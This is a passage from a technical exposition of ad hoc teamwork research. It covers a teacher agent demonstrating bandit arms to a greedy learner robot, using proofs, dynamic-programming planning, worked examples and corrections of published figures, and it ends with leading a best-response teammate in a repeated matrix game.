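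Up to the match, T contains k pulls of Arm∗. S contains 2j pulls, of which k are of the learner's arms and the other 2j − k are of Arm∗, so T is ahead by 2(k − j) pulls of Arm∗. The plans then run identically until T ends, when S has k − j rounds left. The teacher can pull Arm∗ at most once in each of those rounds, so T finishes at least k − j pulls of Arm∗ ahead. T contains no more pulls of Arm2 than S, because each of T's pulls of Arm2 has a counterpart in S.

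The reconstruction can also run out of payoffs halfway through a round of S, when it is the learner's turn. The teacher then pulls Arm∗ once more. The real learner has the same record as the reconstructed learner, so it makes the pull that completes the round. After that, the teacher can start copying.

If the teacher never gets to copy S, it pulls Arm∗ in all r rounds of T. In S, it can pull Arm∗ at most r − 1 times because it starts with Arm2, so T includes at least one more pull of Arm∗.

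We still have to show that T contains no extra pulls of Arm2. The reconstruction first needs a payoff from Arm2. Payoffs from Arm1 may accumulate unused until the learner pulls Arm2, but the teacher then uses the Arm2 payoff immediately. The reconstruction continues until it needs another payoff from Arm2 or has used all those from Arm1. In the latter case, no payoffs from either arm are left over, so the records match. The teacher therefore never has an unused payoff from Arm2, so every pull of Arm2 in T also occurs in S.

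The example becomes this case if Arm1's next payoffs are all 6. The learner then keeps pulling Arm1 in both plans. T has four pulls of Arm∗ and four of Arm1, while S has three of Arm∗, four of Arm1 and one of Arm2, so T is better by µ∗ − µ2.

T comes out ahead whatever the payoffs turn out to be, so opening with Arm2 is never optimal.

Stone and colleagues note that the queues aren't strictly necessary. An arm's payoffs may depend on when an agent pulls it, or on the payoffs of other arms, as long as the teacher doesn't know anything about that dependence. If the new robot knew that one beach would be crowded on Sunday, it would matter which robot went there on which day, and the teacher could no longer swap a pull in one round for the same pull in another.

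The proof also works only if the learner ignores the order of its payoffs. In the example, the learner saw Arm2's payoff of 2 first in S and last in T. The order doesn't affect an average, but a learner that gave recent payoffs more weight might act differently in the two plans.

### Endless play

*Ad Hoc Teamwork Modeled with Multi-armed Bandits* (Barrett and Stone, 2011) extended these results to a game with no last round. In its version of the beach story, engineers are building a replacement for the old robot, but nobody knows when it will be ready. The robots care about all future rounds but give more weight to the early ones.

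The standard way to express this is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A payoff counts in full in the current round, γ times as much in the next round, γ² times in the round after that, and so on. The factor can reflect an interest rate, which makes early rewards more valuable, or it can be the probability that the game continues after each round. Under the second interpretation, γ = 0.9 means the game lasts ten rounds on average.

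The earlier proof of the duplication rule relied on T dropping the last round of S, and now there isn't one to drop. What T does instead is delay everything that follows the matching record by one round. Let W be the expected value of the best continuation from that record. Suppose the learner is about to pull Armi, and would respond to a demonstration of it by pulling Armj. The expected totals are then:

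- S: µi + µj + γW
- T: µ∗ + µi + γ(µ∗ + µj) + γ²W

T loses γ(1 − γ)W through the delay, so Barrett and Stone need a limit on how large W can be. No round is worth more than µ∗ + µ1 in expectation, so W is at most (µ∗ + µ1)(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals (µ∗ + µ1)/(1 − γ). Hence

(1 − γ)W ≤ µ∗ + µ1.

In words, delaying the rest of the game by one round costs no more than one perfect round. This replaces the finite game's limit on the value of the dropped round. Subtracting S from T and applying the inequality shows that T is better by at least

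µ∗ − [(1 − γ)µj + γµ1].

The expression in square brackets is a weighted average of µj and µ1, and both are below µ∗, so T always wins. (Two lines of the printed derivation have µi where the argument needs µ1, but the conclusion is correct.)

The worst-arm rule also holds when payoffs are discounted and the game has no last round. Stone and colleagues prove the rule by induction on the number of rounds left, which needs a last round to start from, so Barrett and Stone count pulls instead. They show that at every point in the game, T has had more pulls of Arm∗ than S and no more pulls of Arm2 than S. T therefore collects the best payoffs earlier and the worst ones later, and discounting favours both.

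This can be made exact. Let Dn be T's lead over S in expected reward after n rounds, without discounting. The count of pulls shows that every Dn is at least µ∗ − µ1. The discounted lead is

(1 − γ)(D1 + γD2 + γ²D3 + …),

which is a weighted average of those leads, so it is at least µ∗ − µ1 as well.

Barrett and Stone also have to show that teaching is sometimes right in endless play, because otherwise the teacher could exploit forever. They reuse the example with µ∗ = 10, µ1 = 9 and µ2 = 5, in which a demonstration of Arm1 changes the learner's next pull with probability η. They get a lower bound on the value of teaching by assuming that both agents pull Arm2 in every later round, and an upper bound on the value of exploiting by assuming that the teacher then always pulls Arm∗ and the learner Arm1. With η = 0.6 and γ = 0.05, teaching is worth at least 16.92 and exploiting at most 16.0.

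That is enough to prove that such cases exist, but γ = 0.05 means that the game ends after the current round with probability 0.95. It is hardly different from the one-round game. The bounds are also too crude to say much about longer games. Teaching is certain to win only if

4η − 1 > 9γ/(1 − γ).

With η = 0.6, this requires γ to be below about 0.135. Even if the demonstration were certain to work, γ would have to be below 0.25. For larger values, the bounds overlap and don't settle the question.

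A different example shows that teaching can be right for any γ. Suppose Arm∗ is worth 10, Arm1 yields 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and Arm2 always yields 4. Arm1 yielded 0 on its only pull, so the learner prefers Arm2. If the teacher never demonstrates Arm1, the learner will pull Arm2 forever, and every round will be worth 10 + 4 = 14. If the teacher demonstrates Arm1 once and pulls Arm∗ from then on, the first round is worth 9 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 17.5. Later rounds are worth at least 14 each, because the learner does no worse than Arm2. One demonstration is therefore better than none. The teacher should demonstrate Arm1 immediately, because another 4 from Arm2 would leave the averages unchanged and the teacher would face the same decision again.

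This example is easy to settle because the learner can't discover its mistake alone. In Barrett and Stone's example, by contrast, the learner rates Arm2 at 7 when it is worth 5, so it could return to Arm1 on its own after a few ordinary payoffs from Arm2.

### When the learner has more than two arms

The duplication rule and its proof stay the same if the learner has arms Arm1 to Armz, ordered from best to worst. Whichever arm the learner is about to pull, the teacher does better to pull Arm∗ twice and leave that arm's next payoff to the learner.

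The worst-arm rule becomes "never pull Armz", but the published argument has a gap. Stone and colleagues treat all the learner's arms except Armz as one combined arm with an irregular distribution, and then apply the two-arm proof. They reason that pulling Armz doesn't affect the other arms' averages, so the combined arm should produce the same sequence of payoffs in both plans. That would be true if only the learner pulled those arms. But the teacher in S may demonstrate some of them, and this can change which one the learner pulls next. For instance, in S the combined arm might produce a payoff from Arm1 and then one from Arm2, because the teacher demonstrated Arm2, while the learner in T pulls Arm1 twice. The reconstruction would then lack the Arm2 payoff it needs, even though the combined arm had produced enough payoffs in total.

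Barrett and Stone use the same shortcut for endless play. The rule may still be true for more than two learner arms. It does hold in the last round, because opening with Armz yields at most µz + µ1 and exploiting yields at least µ∗ + µz. By the duplication rule, it also holds whenever the learner is about to pull Armz.

If the learner already prefers its best arm, the teacher should not teach when there are only two arms. More surprisingly, when there are three, the teacher should sometimes demonstrate the second-best arm, even though the learner is about to pull the best one.

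Stone and colleagues give an example in which every arm returns 1 or 0 and two rounds are left. The teacher's own arm returns 1 with probability p∗ = 0.101.

| Arm | Success probability | Successes / pulls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm1 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| Arm2 | 0.095 | 1/4 | 0.250 |
| Arm3 | 0.0001 | 7/24 | 0.292 |

Arm1 and Arm2 are almost equally good, and Arm3 is nearly worthless. The learner ranks Arm1 first, Arm3 second and Arm2 last. If its next pull of Arm1 fails, which happens nine times out of ten, Arm1's average falls to 1/4 and Arm3 then has the highest average.

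Suppose the teacher starts with Arm∗. The first round is worth 0.101 + 0.1 = 0.201. If the learner's pull succeeds, the teacher exploits again, and the last round is also worth 0.201. If it fails, the teacher's best choice is to demonstrate Arm1, since one success would put it back in the lead. That makes the last round worth 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.11009. The total is

0.201 + 0.1 × 0.201 + 0.9 × 0.11009 = 0.3202.

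Now suppose the teacher starts with Arm2, for 0.095.

- With probability 0.095, the demonstration succeeds. Arm2's average rises to 2/5, so the learner pulls Arm2. Even if that pull fails, Arm2 has two successes in six pulls, which is still better than Arm3's record. Arm1 also stays at 1/3, so the learner will not pull Arm3 in the last round. If the learner breaks ties at random, its first pull and the last round are worth 0.2933 together.
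- With probability 0.905, the demonstration fails. The learner pulls Arm1, and the game continues as it would have after a pull of Arm∗. The learner's first pull and the last round are worth 0.2192 together.

The total is 0.095 + 0.095 × 0.2933 + 0.905 × 0.2192 = 0.3212, so demonstrating Arm2 is better by about 0.001. The article prints 0.3215, which is slightly too high. If the demonstration succeeds and the learner's own pull of Arm2 fails, Arm1 and Arm2 are tied at 1/3, and the exact total depends on which one the learner then chooses. It is 0.3210 with Arm2 and 0.3214 with Arm1, and demonstrating Arm2 is better either way.

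The teacher demonstrates Arm2 so that a second decent arm ranks above Arm3 in case Arm1 disappoints. It isn't trying to persuade the learner that Arm2 is better than Arm1. The demonstration lowers the probability that the learner finishes on Arm3 from 0.81 to about 0.73. Demonstrating Arm1 would help less, because the learner is about to pull Arm1 anyway.

An example with normally distributed payoffs shows this more clearly. The learner's averages are 5.02 for Arm1, 5.01 for Arm3 and 5 for Arm2, each from one pull. Arm1 has an expected payoff of 9 and a standard deviation of 100, so one more pull has about a 48% chance of dropping its average below Arm3's. Arm2 has an expected payoff of 8 and a standard deviation of only 2, so one demonstration has about a 93% chance of lifting its average above Arm3's. Stone and colleagues give Arm3 a very negative expected payoff, so even a small reduction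 in the chance that the learner pulls it is worth more than the 2 the teacher gives up by demonstrating Arm2.

Both examples start from histories that would almost never occur, such as seven successes in 24 pulls of an arm that succeeds once in 10,000. Stone and colleagues acknowledge this and give a third example with a more likely history. Arm∗ always pays 1. The other arms each have two equally likely payoffs: 10 or −9 for Arm1, 1 or −1 for Arm2, and 0 or −1,000,000 for Arm3. Arm1 has paid 10 once and −9 once, so its average is 0.5. Arm2 and Arm3 have each been pulled once, paying −1 and 0. Each of these averages had a 50% chance of occurring. Two rounds are left.

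The learner is about to pull Arm1. If it gets −9, Arm1's average becomes negative and Arm3 has the highest average, at 0. If the teacher exploited in the first round, its best remaining option is to demonstrate Arm1 and hope for a 10, so the learner ends up pulling Arm3 with probability 1/4. If the teacher instead demonstrated Arm2 and got a 1, Arm2's average is also 0. Then, if demonstrating Arm1 doesn't yield a 10, the learner has to choose between Arm2 and Arm3. If it chooses at random, demonstrating Arm2 in the first round lowers the overall probability that the learner pulls Arm3 to 3/16. A pull of Arm3 loses half a million on average, so this reduction easily justifies giving up a payoff of 1. But demonstrating Arm2 would gain nothing if the learner always chose Arm3 in a tie.

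The published work is less clear about whether the same can happen in endless play. Barrett and Stone only hypothesise that demonstrating a lower-ranked arm can be the right choice in that setting, and they leave the question to future research. Stone and colleagues, however, later described the results for more than three arms as verified for endless play.

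## How is the teacher's best plan computed, and how often does it include teaching?

The duplication and worst-arm rules don't determine when the teacher should demonstrate Arm1 to a learner that is about to pull Arm2. With several rounds left, the answer depends partly on how the teacher will respond to later payoffs. Stone and Kraus used dynamic programming to solve this problem for arms that pay 1 or 0. This method solves the smallest versions of a problem first, then uses the stored answers to solve larger ones. Stone and colleagues later published the full program under the name TeachOrExploit.

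### Working backwards from the last round

The learner ignores the order of its payoffs, so its choices depend only on the number of successes and pulls for each arm (m1 and n1 for the first, m2 and n2 for the second). These four numbers and the number of rounds left, r, make up the state of the game. The teacher's best plan from a given state is the same however the game reached it, so the program only has to compute that plan once.

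This saves a lot of computation. If the teacher exploits, a round can change the learner's record in two ways, because the learner's pull either succeeds or fails. If the teacher demonstrates Arm1, there are four ways, because the demonstration can also succeed or fail. With six branches per round, a 15-round game has 6¹⁵, or about 470 billion, different courses of play, but in the example Stone and Kraus report, these pass through only 81,600 states.

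With no rounds left, every state is worth 0. From these values the program computes the values of the states with one round left, then two, and so on back to the start. Let W be the stored value of the state in which the next round begins. W(1+) is that value after a success on Arm1, and W(1−) is the value after a failure. W(2+) and W(2−) are the same for Arm2.

If the teacher exploits, the expected total from the current state is one of these:

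- The learner is about to pull Arm1: p∗ + p1 + p1W(1+) + (1 − p1)W(1−)
- The learner is about to pull Arm2: p∗ + p2 + p2W(2+) + (1 − p2)W(2−)

If both arms are untested, the program takes the average of the two formulas.

If the teacher demonstrates Arm1, the expected total is

p1 + p1A + (1 − p1)B,

where A is the value of everything that follows a successful demonstration, beginning with the learner's pull, and B is the value of everything that follows a failed one. In the case that makes teaching attractive, the learner pulls Arm1 after a success and Arm2 after a failure. Then

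- A = p1 + p1W(1+, 1+) + (1 − p1)W(1+, 1−)
- B = p2 + p2W(1−, 2+) + (1 − p2)W(1−, 2−)

The program also has to cover demonstrations that don't affect the learner's next pull. If one success wouldn't put Arm1 in the lead, the learner pulls Arm2 in A as well. If Arm1 would lead even after a failure, the learner pulls Arm1 in B as well.

The program compares the totals for exploiting and teaching, then stores the larger one along with the action that achieves it. Once it has worked back to the first round, it has the best action for every state the game could reach. The teacher can then look up each later decision as the payoffs come in.

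### How the work grows

The program only visits states that can be reached from the starting position. After k rounds, Arm1 can have anywhere from 0 to 2k new pulls, because both agents can pull it. Arm2 can have at most k, because only the learner pulls it, and the exact range depends on how often Arm1 was pulled. For example, suppose Arm1 has one new pull after two rounds. Arm2 then has one new pull if the learner pulled Arm1, or two if the teacher did. Each arm can have any number of new successes from 0 up to its number of new pulls.

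In a game of R rounds, n1 and m1 can each take about 2R values, and n2, m2 and r can each take about R. Stone and Kraus multiply these to get an upper limit of 4R⁵ states. The program does a fixed amount of work for each state, so its running time and memory use grow at most as the fifth power of R.

For 15 rounds, the limit is about 3 million states, far above the actual 81,600. Adding up the ranges exactly shows that the number of states approaches R⁵/12 in long games. But doubling the number of rounds still multiplies the work by about 32, and a game of 100 rounds has roughly 870 million states.

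Each extra learner arm adds two numbers to the state, its successes and its pulls. With z learner arms, time and memory therefore grow as R^(2z+1), which is R^7 for three arms and R^9 for four. The teacher also has more demonstrations to compare in each state.

The same program works if an arm's two possible payoffs are numbers other than 1 and 0, including negative numbers. If an arm has more than two possible payoffs, Stone and colleagues add another loop for each possible payoff of each arm, which raises the exponent again. This would be a serious problem for the can-collecting robots, whose hauls could be any whole number up to some maximum, but the extra loops seem avoidable. The learner acts only on each arm's total and number of pulls, so the program could store the total without recording how often each haul occurred. If a haul is at most 20 cans, each total has up to about 20 times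 as many possible values as in the binary case, but the work still grows as R⁵.

Stone and Kraus add that, under restrictive assumptions they don't spell out, the program extends to the variant where the teacher has to learn which payoff distribution belongs to which arm.

### A two-round game, branch by branch

An earlier example had p∗ = 0.5, p1 = 0.4 and p2 = 0.16. Arm1 had one success in three pulls and Arm2 had two in five, so the learner was about to pull Arm2. With one round left, exploiting was slightly better than teaching, with an expected payoff of 0.66 against 0.656. Now suppose two rounds are left.

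The last round is worth 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 if Arm1 is ahead by then. If Arm2 is ahead, it is worth 0.66, because the teacher does better by exploiting than by attempting a last demonstration.

If the teacher exploits in the first round, that round is worth 0.66, and the learner's pull of Arm2 has two possible results:

- With probability 0.16 it succeeds. Arm2's record becomes 3/6, which keeps it ahead, and the last round is worth 0.66.
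- With probability 0.84 it fails. Arm2's record becomes 2/6, exactly level with Arm1's 1/3. The program assumes that the learner now pulls Arm2, so the last round is again worth 0.66.

Exploiting is therefore worth 0.66 + 0.66 = 1.32.

If the teacher demonstrates Arm1 in the first round, that round is worth 0.656, as before. There are four ways it can go:

| Demonstration | Learner's pull | Probability | Arm1's record | Arm2's record | Value of last round |
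|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Arm1 succeeds | 0.16 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 0.9 |
| Succeeds | Arm1 fails | 0.24 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0.66 |
| Fails | Arm2 succeeds | 0.096 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 0.66 |
| Fails | Arm2 fails | 0.504 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 0.66 |

On average the last round is worth 0.16 × 0.9 + 0.84 × 0.66 = 0.6984. Teaching is therefore worth 0.656 + 0.6984 = 1.3544, and the teacher should teach. Stone and colleagues give the same two totals and explain that a second round gives the learner enough time to use what the teacher has shown it.

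That conclusion depends on which arm the learner pulls when its two averages are equal. The article doesn't give a rule for ties between two tested arms. In the printed program, the learner pulls Arm2 unless a successful demonstration has just produced the tie, in which case it pulls Arm1.

Suppose instead that the learner breaks every tie at random. A last round that starts with a tie is then worth 0.5 + (0.4 + 0.16)/2 = 0.78. The totals become:

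- Exploiting: 0.66 + 0.16 × 0.66 + 0.84 × 0.78 = 1.4208
- Teaching: 0.656 + 0.16 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.78 + 0.6 × 0.66 = 1.3832

The teacher should now exploit. Both plans gain from the new rule, but exploiting gains more because it leads to a tie with probability 0.84, compared with 0.24 for teaching. Ties are common when payoffs are 1 or 0 and the learner has seen only a few of them, so the designer of the new robot would need to know how the old one breaks ties.

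### Why more time doesn't always favour teaching

One would expect a lesson to become more valuable as the learner gets more time to use it. In this example, though, the published answers change direction three times as the game gets longer:

| Rounds left | Best action in the published results |
|---|---|
| 1 | Exploit |
| 2 | Teach |
| 3 or 4 | Exploit |
| 5 to 16 | Teach |

Sixteen rounds is as far as Stone and colleagues report. For three rounds, the printed program gives 2.1548 for exploiting and 2.1185 for teaching.

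With three rounds left instead of two, the learner has enough time to correct itself. Arm2 succeeds only 16% of the time, so its record of 2/5 overstates its success rate and will probably get worse. After one failure, Arm2 is tied with Arm1 at 1/3, and under the program's rule the learner pulls Arm2 again. After a second failure, Arm2's record falls to 2/7 and the learner switches to Arm1. The probability of two failures in a row is 0.84² = 0.71, so the learner has a good chance of making its last pull from Arm1 without any help. With two rounds left, the game ends before the learner can switch.

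A failed demonstration also delays the learner's switch away from Arm2. It lowers Arm1's observed success rate from 1/3 to 1/4, so Arm2 would then need to fail four times in a row to fall behind. Demonstrations of Arm1 fail 60% of the time, so in a three-round game, a teacher who demonstrates Arm1 is more likely to keep the learner on Arm2 than to get it to switch.

This also explains why the tie rule matters so much in the two-round game. If the learner breaks ties at random, it switches half the time after a single failure from Arm2, so it can correct itself one round earlier. Teaching is then no longer the best choice with two rounds left. With three rounds left, the teacher should still exploit, by 2.2070 to 2.1492. The published answers for longer games come from the program with its own tie rule and would need recomputing for a learner that breaks ties at random.

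Stone and Kraus also found a case in which adding a second round changes the teacher's best action from teaching to exploiting. The success probabilities are p∗ = 0.076075, p1 = 0.076 and p2 = 0.075. Arm1 has 3,020 successes in 40,000 pulls, an average of 0.0755. Arm2 has 910 in 12,052, a slightly higher average of about 0.075506, so the learner prefers Arm2.

With one round left, a demonstration gives up 0.000075 in expected payoff and gains 0.076 × 0.001 = 0.000076, so the teacher should teach. With two rounds left, teaching is worth 0.302228 and exploiting 0.303075, so the teacher should exploit. Stone and Kraus explain that the learner will almost surely "teach itself" in this case. It is about to pull Arm2, which fails with probability 0.925, and one failure lowers Arm2's average to just under 0.0755. The learner then switches to Arm1 for the last round.

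That is only half of the explanation, because the learner can still pull Arm2 and see it fail when the teacher demonstrates Arm1. The other half is again the failed demonstration, which has a probability of 0.924. It lowers Arm1's average to about 0.075498, so a failure from Arm2 is no longer enough to put Arm1 ahead. Arm1 therefore leads before the last round with probability 0.925 if the teacher exploits but only 0.076 if it teaches. If failed demonstrations didn't have this effect, teaching would be worth about 0.303082 and would still be narrowly better.

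Stone and Kraus note that this starting position isn't particularly unlikely, since both averages are close to the true probabilities. However, the wrong choice loses less than 0.001.

The best action can also depend on how many pulls lie behind an average. With the earlier probabilities, Arm2 at 2/5 and four rounds left, Stone and colleagues report that the teacher should exploit if Arm1 has one success in three pulls but teach if it has two in six. The longer record favours teaching here, whereas in a one-round game it can only count against teaching. Part of the reason is probably that a failed demonstration lowers 2/6 only to 2/7, but lowers 1/3 to 1/4. Arm2 falls below 2/7 after three failures but needs four to fall below 1/4, so with the longer record the learner can still return to Arm1 for its last pull.

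### How many states call for teaching?

Stone and Kraus counted how often teaching was the best action in a 15-round game with the same three probabilities, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.16. Each of the learner's arms started with one success in one pull. Of the 81,600 states they examined, the teacher should exploit in 80,300 and teach in 1,300, or 1.6%. They say exploiting generally seems best in at least 90% of states, and usually in many more, even in games where the teacher should start by teaching.

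The count gives every state the same weight, including states that would almost never occur, such as one in which Arm2 has succeeded on all of its pulls for 14 rounds, and states that a teacher following the best plan would never enter. The share of turns a teacher would spend teaching may therefore differ from 1.6%.

Some of the result also follows directly from the setup. The duplication rule determines the action in every state in which Arm1 is ahead. The 22,800 last-round states, 28% of the total, must also all come out as "exploit", because with these probabilities a final demonstration never gains more expected reward than it gives up. With a slightly lower p∗, teaching would have been the better choice in some of these last-round states.

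Still, the count led Stone and Kraus to suggest that "don't teach" might be a sensible default when payoffs are normally distributed and the best plan is too hard to compute.

### Normally distributed payoffs over several rounds

When payoffs are normally distributed, the teacher can use a formula to decide what to do in the last round. For longer games, Stone and Kraus found no practical exact method. Pulling an arm that pays 1 or 0 leads to one of two new records, but pulling an arm with normally distributed payoffs can lead to infinitely many, so the program can't make a table with an entry for each.

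The teacher can estimate the answer by sampling. With two rounds left, it draws random first-round payoffs as if it had chosen to exploit, then uses the one-round formula to value the resulting position. It repeats this many times and takes the average, then does the same for teaching. With three rounds left, each sample requires a full two-round estimate. With 2,000 samples per choice, a two-round game requires 4,000 uses of the formula, a three-round game 16 million, and a four-round game 64 billion.

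Stone and Kraus point out that the normal distribution could instead be replaced with a discrete approximation, which would allow the dynamic program to be used. They give no results for this, but it looks more promising than nested sampling. If payoffs are rounded to the nearest tenth, for example, the totals are also multiples of a tenth, so different histories again lead to the same states. The computing time then depends mainly on how fine the rounding has to be.

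Stone and Kraus did use sampling for two-round games. One game started from the earlier example with expected payoffs of 10, 9 and 7, in which the learner had seen 6.99 from Arm1 and 8 from Arm2. Exploiting beats teaching by only 0.004 with one round left, but teaching is better with two rounds left, with an average total of 34.4 against 34.2. They report that the result held across several sets of 2,000 samples.

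They also recorded what the position looked like before the last round:

| | After exploiting | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Arm1 ahead | 29.5% | 64.0% |
| Arm2 ahead, worth teaching | 39.2% | 14.1% |
| Arm2 ahead, not worth teaching | 31.4% | 22.0% |
| Average value of the last round | 17.737 | 18.322 |

Most of teaching's advantage comes from more than doubling the chance that Arm1 leads before the last round. However, the printed totals are inconsistent with the table. The first round is worth 17 with exploiting and 16.996 with teaching, so the totals should be about 34.7 for exploiting and 35.3 for teaching. Teaching is still better, and by a larger margin than in the published figures.

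In the earlier example with µ∗ = 2.025, µ1 = 2 and µ2 = 1, the best action changes in the opposite direction. Arm2 returns almost exactly 1 every time, and the learner has seen 3 from Arm1 and 3.4 from Arm2. With one round left, the teacher should teach. With two rounds left, Stone and Kraus say it should exploit, because the learner will find out about Arm2 by pulling it.

Their conclusion is right, but their printed numbers contradict it. They give teaching an expected total of 8.85, of which 4.025 comes from the last round, and exploiting an expected total of 8.70, of which 3.750 comes from the last round. Both totals are impossible, because each round is worth at most 2.025 + 2 = 4.025 in expectation, so two rounds are worth at most 8.05.

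The correct value of exploiting is 7.05. The first round is worth 2.025 + 1 = 3.025. The learner's pull of Arm2 yields about 1, which lowers that arm's average from 3.4 to 2.2, so Arm1 then has the higher average. The last round is worth 4.025.

Teaching is worth about 6.8 in total. The first round is worth 3.036. The demonstration has a 27% chance of paying less than 1.4, in which case Arm1's average falls below 2.2 and the learner stays with Arm2 even after seeing how little it pays. The last round is worth about 3.78 on average. The paper's 4.025 and 3.750 therefore appear to be the right last-round values, or close to them, with their labels swapped.

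### Three rules of thumb

Since they couldn't compute the best plan for longer games with normal payoffs, Stone and Kraus tested three simple rules for the teacher:

- never teach
- teach whenever Arm2 has the higher average
- teach whenever it would be right to do so if this were the last round

The last-round rule sometimes calls for a demonstration that the best plan doesn't include, as the example with µ∗ = 2.025 shows. Extra rounds therefore don't always make teaching more worthwhile. If they did, the rule would be especially attractive, because any demonstration it called for would also be in the best plan.

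For the test, Stone and Kraus drew µ1 and µ2 at random between 0 and 10, with µ1 as the larger, and drew the standard deviations between 0 and 1. Each of the learner's arms started with one payoff. There are six orderings of µ1, µ2 and the two first payoffs in which Arm2 looks better than Arm1, and they redrew the payoffs until they got the ordering they wanted. They created five starting positions for each ordering. From each position, they played every rule ten times at each of nine game lengths: 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 rounds.

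Each rule beat the other two in some circumstances. The papers don't report which rule did best in which circumstances or by how much, so the result is little help in choosing a rule. They also don't report how µ∗ was set, although a high enough value would make "never teach" do best every time.

Each rule can lead to bad decisions. Suppose µ∗ = 10, payoffs from Arm1 have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 2, and Arm2 always pays 7. The learner has seen one unlucky payoff of 4.8 from Arm1. A demonstration would need to pay more than 9.2 to make the learner switch, which has a probability of 0.46. In the last round, teaching would gain 0.46 × 2 = 0.92 on average and lose 1, so a teacher following the last-round rule doesn't teach. The rule gives the same result with 100 rounds left. If the teacher exploits, Arm2 pays the learner 7 again and both averages stay the same, so the teacher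 faces the same decision in the next round and never teaches. The team gets 17 per round for the whole game. Teaching whenever Arm2 is ahead would be far better here, because each demonstration gives up only 1, while every later round in which the learner pulls Arm1 instead of Arm2 gains 2.

That rule has the opposite weakness. It ignores how much reward the teacher gives up by demonstrating and how likely the demonstration is to work, so it keeps teaching even when µ∗ is far above µ1. It also interferes with learners that are about to correct themselves. In the two-round game with µ∗ = 2.025, "never teach" gets 7.05, while the other two rules start with a demonstration and get less.

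### Approximate planning in later work

Stone and Kraus named better rules for the teacher as one of the main open problems. The direct follow-up, Barrett and Stone's endless version, didn't address it, because that work extended the theorems and not the program. *Making Friends in the Dark*, a 2023 paper on ad hoc teamwork, lists their version as the next work after the 2010 planner.

The same research group later studied approximate planning for a related bandit problem, in which the agents can all pull the same arms and send each other messages. Barrett and colleagues found that computing the exact best plan became impractical as the problem grew, so they used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many games from the current position. In these games, the planner tries each of its options, predicts its teammates' responses, and samples the payoffs. It chooses among its options with the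 same kind of uncertainty bonus that a UCB player uses, so most of its simulations test options that look good or that it has hardly tried. They warn that the method isn't guaranteed to find the best plan with limited computation, but it did better than the simple strategies they compared it with.

Tree search could be useful for normally distributed payoffs because it doesn't need to run a complete estimate for every sample. But simulated games with continuous payoffs almost never reach exactly the same position twice, so the planner would have to group similar payoffs together to learn from earlier simulations. Barrett and colleagues tested tree search only on arms that pay 1 or 0.

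*Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018) also treats the teaching of a bandit learner as a planning problem. Only the learner pulls arms. After each pull, the teacher decides whether to show the learner a 1 or a 0, which need not match the reward the arm would really have given. In one example, the learner tries a poor arm that is close to a very good one. The teacher's best response is to show a 1, because the learner assumes that similar arms have similar rewards and will try nearby arms next.

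Peltola and colleagues mention that tree search is effective for this kind of planning problem, but they mainly study a teacher that looks only one step ahead. This resembles Stone and Kraus's last-round rule, except that the teacher's response can't change the pull the learner has just made and the teacher earns nothing itself, so it only has to choose the response that leads to the better next pull. In Peltola and colleagues' experiments, this kind of planning improved the learner's results. That is encouraging for short-sighted planning in general, but it is weak evidence about a teacher that has to give up reward for each lesson.

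A simpler possibility is a rule for when to stop. *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (2012) considers a teacher that pulls arms so that a learner can estimate each arm's expected payoff. Ordinary statistics gives a number of pulls that is enough to make an accurate estimate very likely. This teacher knows the true values, so it can stop earlier if the learner's average for an arm is already close enough to the truth, which halves the expected number of pulls. A greedy teammate needs even less teaching, because it only needs the right arm to have the highest average. By the duplication rule, the teacher should stop demonstrating Arm1 as soon as Arm1 has the highest average among the learner's arms.

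## How can an informed agent steer a partner who acts at the same time?

In the bandit, the learner chooses after seeing the payoff from the teacher's pull. In *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009) studied how an informed agent can influence a partner when both choose at the same time and the payoff depends on the combination of their choices. They call this problem leading, and Stone and colleagues discussed it alongside the bandit in their 2013 article.

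The leader and its partner play the same game repeatedly. In each round, a table gives the team's payoff for their pair of actions. The partner assumes that the leader will choose actions in the same proportions as in its last few moves, and plays the best response, which is the action with the highest average payoff under that assumption. For example, if the partner remembers the moves a1, a0, a1 and a1, it expects a1 with probability 3/4 and a0 with probability 1/4.

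### Why the longer route can be cheaper

Stone and colleagues use this table, in which the leader picks the row and the partner picks the column:

| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| a1 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| a2 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The agents have been playing a0 and b0, which yields 25 a round. They would get 40 from a2 and b2, but the partner won't play b2 while it expects a0, because a0 and b2 together yield 0. Suppose the partner remembers only the leader's last move. It then plays b0 in the round after a0, b1 after a1, and b2 after a2.

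The leader can jump straight to a2 or go through a1 first:

| Round | Direct route | Payoff | Route through a1 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a0, b0 | 25 | a0, b0 | 25 |
| 2 | a2, b0 | 0 | a1, b0 | 10 |
| 3 | a2, b2 | 40 | a2, b1 | 33 |
| 4 onwards | a2, b2 | 40 | a2, b2 | 40 |

A route's loss is the total payoff it gives up compared with getting 40 every round. The direct route loses 15 + 40 = 55, and the route through a1 loses 15 + 30 + 7 = 52. The longer route is better because it avoids the round that loses 40.

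Leading is worthwhile only if the game lasts long enough. With two rounds left after the first, the leader should stay at a0, because staying yields 25 + 25 = 50 and going through a1 yields 10 + 33 = 43. With three left, going through a1 yields 83 and staying yields 75. Stone and colleagues assume that the game always lasts long enough, so their leader, unlike the bandit teacher, doesn't have to keep track of the rounds left.

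### Finding the cheapest route

The leader's current action fixes the partner's next one. The leader therefore only has to choose the best row to play against a column it already knows, and dynamic programming can find the whole route. The program starts from the best pair and works outwards:

1. The pair (a2, b2) costs 0.
2. After any pair with a2, the partner plays b2. So (a2, b1) costs 7 in total and (a2, b0) costs 40.
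3. After any pair with a1, the partner plays b1, and the leader's cheapest continuation is (a2, b1). So (a1, b0) costs 30 + 7 = 37.
4. After (a0, b0), the partner plays b0 again. The leader can continue with (a2, b0) for 40 or (a1, b0) for 37, so it picks a1, and the total is 15 + 37 = 52.

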